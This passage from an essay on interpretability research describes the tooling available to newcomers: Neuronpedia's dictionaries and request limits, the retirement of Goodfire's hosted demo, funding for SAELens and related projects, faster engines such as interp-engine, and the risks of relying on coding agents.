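Newcomers who don't train their own dictionaries can only study what someone else has covered. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin added dictionaries for eight Qwen and Olmo models to Neuronpedia. Adam Karvonen had trained four of them, Alibaba's Qwen team three and Bartosz Cywiński one. Each covered a single layer near the middle of its model. If what a newcomer wants to study happens in another layer, they have to train a dictionary, change the model or change the question. Changing the question is easiest, so the dictionaries available probably influence what people study.

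Two newcomers who load the same dictionary and find the same feature have not confirmed it independently, because any fault in the dictionary affects both findings. This is a particular concern with the first Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries all started from the same seed.

People who rely on the website also depend on what its owners choose to run. Neuronpedia's *Steering* gives a limit of 240 steering requests an hour. Trying 20 features at five strengths on ten prompts would take 1,000 requests, or over four hours. For natural language autoencoders, the limit in May was 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, enough for about two pages of text. Researchers can ask for more. Visitors can only browse some dictionaries. For example, they can read the pages for Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct* but have to contact the team before searching it with their own text.

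A hosted service can also close. In September 2024 the company Goodfire opened a free website where people could steer Llama 3 8B with labelled features. Goodfire had retired the demo and its API by February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Any project that called the API stopped working. A host also decides what newcomers can study. Goodfire had removed many harmful features from the site, and safety researchers had to write in to get them.

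Goodfire put the weights of its dictionaries for two later models on Hugging Face, covering one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. It is therefore safer for newcomers to save the weights and the results of every request than to depend on the website.

Neuronpedia would be easier to replace, although somebody would still have to pay for the GPUs. Its licence lets anyone copy and change its code and data. The data Lin released in 2025 included more than 50 million labels and 3 billion recorded activations. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* page offers complete downloads for some dictionaries. According to an older version of the page, most others would be provided within 48 hours of an email.

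The money behind these tools is modest and mostly charitable. Lin built the first version on a three-month grant and paid some of the bills personally. By 2025 Lin was thanking the Long Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, takes donations through its legal host, Ashgro. Its listed donors include David Chanin, who also does much of the work on SAELens. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists $6,800 for SAELens and Decode's other projects, and $13,000 in bridge funding for TransformerLens.

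Circuit projects also depend on a few people, but SAELens takes more work to maintain. Decode Research names four maintainers for it: Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin. They have to keep up with new models, new kinds of dictionary and other people's file formats. If they stopped, existing dictionaries would still work with a few lines of PyTorch, but newcomers would lose the easy way to load them.

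### Faster engines and coding agents

In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software that now runs its models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, interp-engine was about seven times faster and produced the same output. The throughput figure is probably higher because it counts all the work done at once, while the demonstration timed a single answer.

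*vLLM-Lens* reports similar gains, reading one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model at 8.1 times the speed of Transformers and 44.8 times that of TransformerLens. Both tools build on vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly. In each case the developers tested their own software, and the vLLM-Lens paper warns that its results may favour the cluster used to tune the tool.

Even a fortyfold speedup would hardly shorten a first project on a small model, because computing takes well under an hour of the 54 hours estimated above. The speed matters more to people who study large models, and to everyone who shares Neuronpedia's GPUs, because Lin expects it to allow higher limits, longer inputs and bigger models. Researchers can also study big models through *NNsight and NDIF*, a shared service that runs their experiments on its own hardware.

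The routine parts of interp-engine may be the more useful ones for newcomers. It uses the same 34 names for places inside every supported model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and a calculator picks the smallest GPU that will do the job. Lin's team also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools that a beginner would have been unlikely to spot alone.

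Lin expects people to use interp-engine through coding agents, which have probably reduced the work of writing code more than any library has. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues wrote that getting started on research often took "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". With the framework by Zach Goldfine, the ARENA student, for example, a user can ask an agent in one sentence to repeat a published experiment on a small Qwen model, and the agent runs it on a laptop and submits the results. Goldfine used the framework to draft a replication of an Anthropic paper on emotions across six open models. Orchestra Research has also published SAELens instructions that the Hermes agent can load. They require version 6 or later, which should help because much of the example code online is older.

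Agents also make circuit projects easier, because they can write patching code as readily as SAELens code. Convenience is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer sparse autoencoders. But an agent can't train a suite like Gemma Scope or label millions of features for a few dollars.

The risk is that an agent makes mistakes the user can't see. Errors in loading a dictionary are already easy to miss, and a newcomer who didn't write the code has even less reason to suspect them. The people who receive the work may then have to find them. In May, Lin and Chanin listed projects for people without much experience and asked them to "use the AI as a copilot, not the director" rather than paste the task into an agent and paste the answer back.

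Used that way, agents could save the most time on checks and comparisons, which take 22 hours and make the feature study nearly as long as the circuit project. Much of that work is repetitive coding with a clear right answer, such as training a probe or scoring thousands of random directions. A newcomer could have an agent run all the simple methods on the first afternoon and read the results before opening any feature pages.
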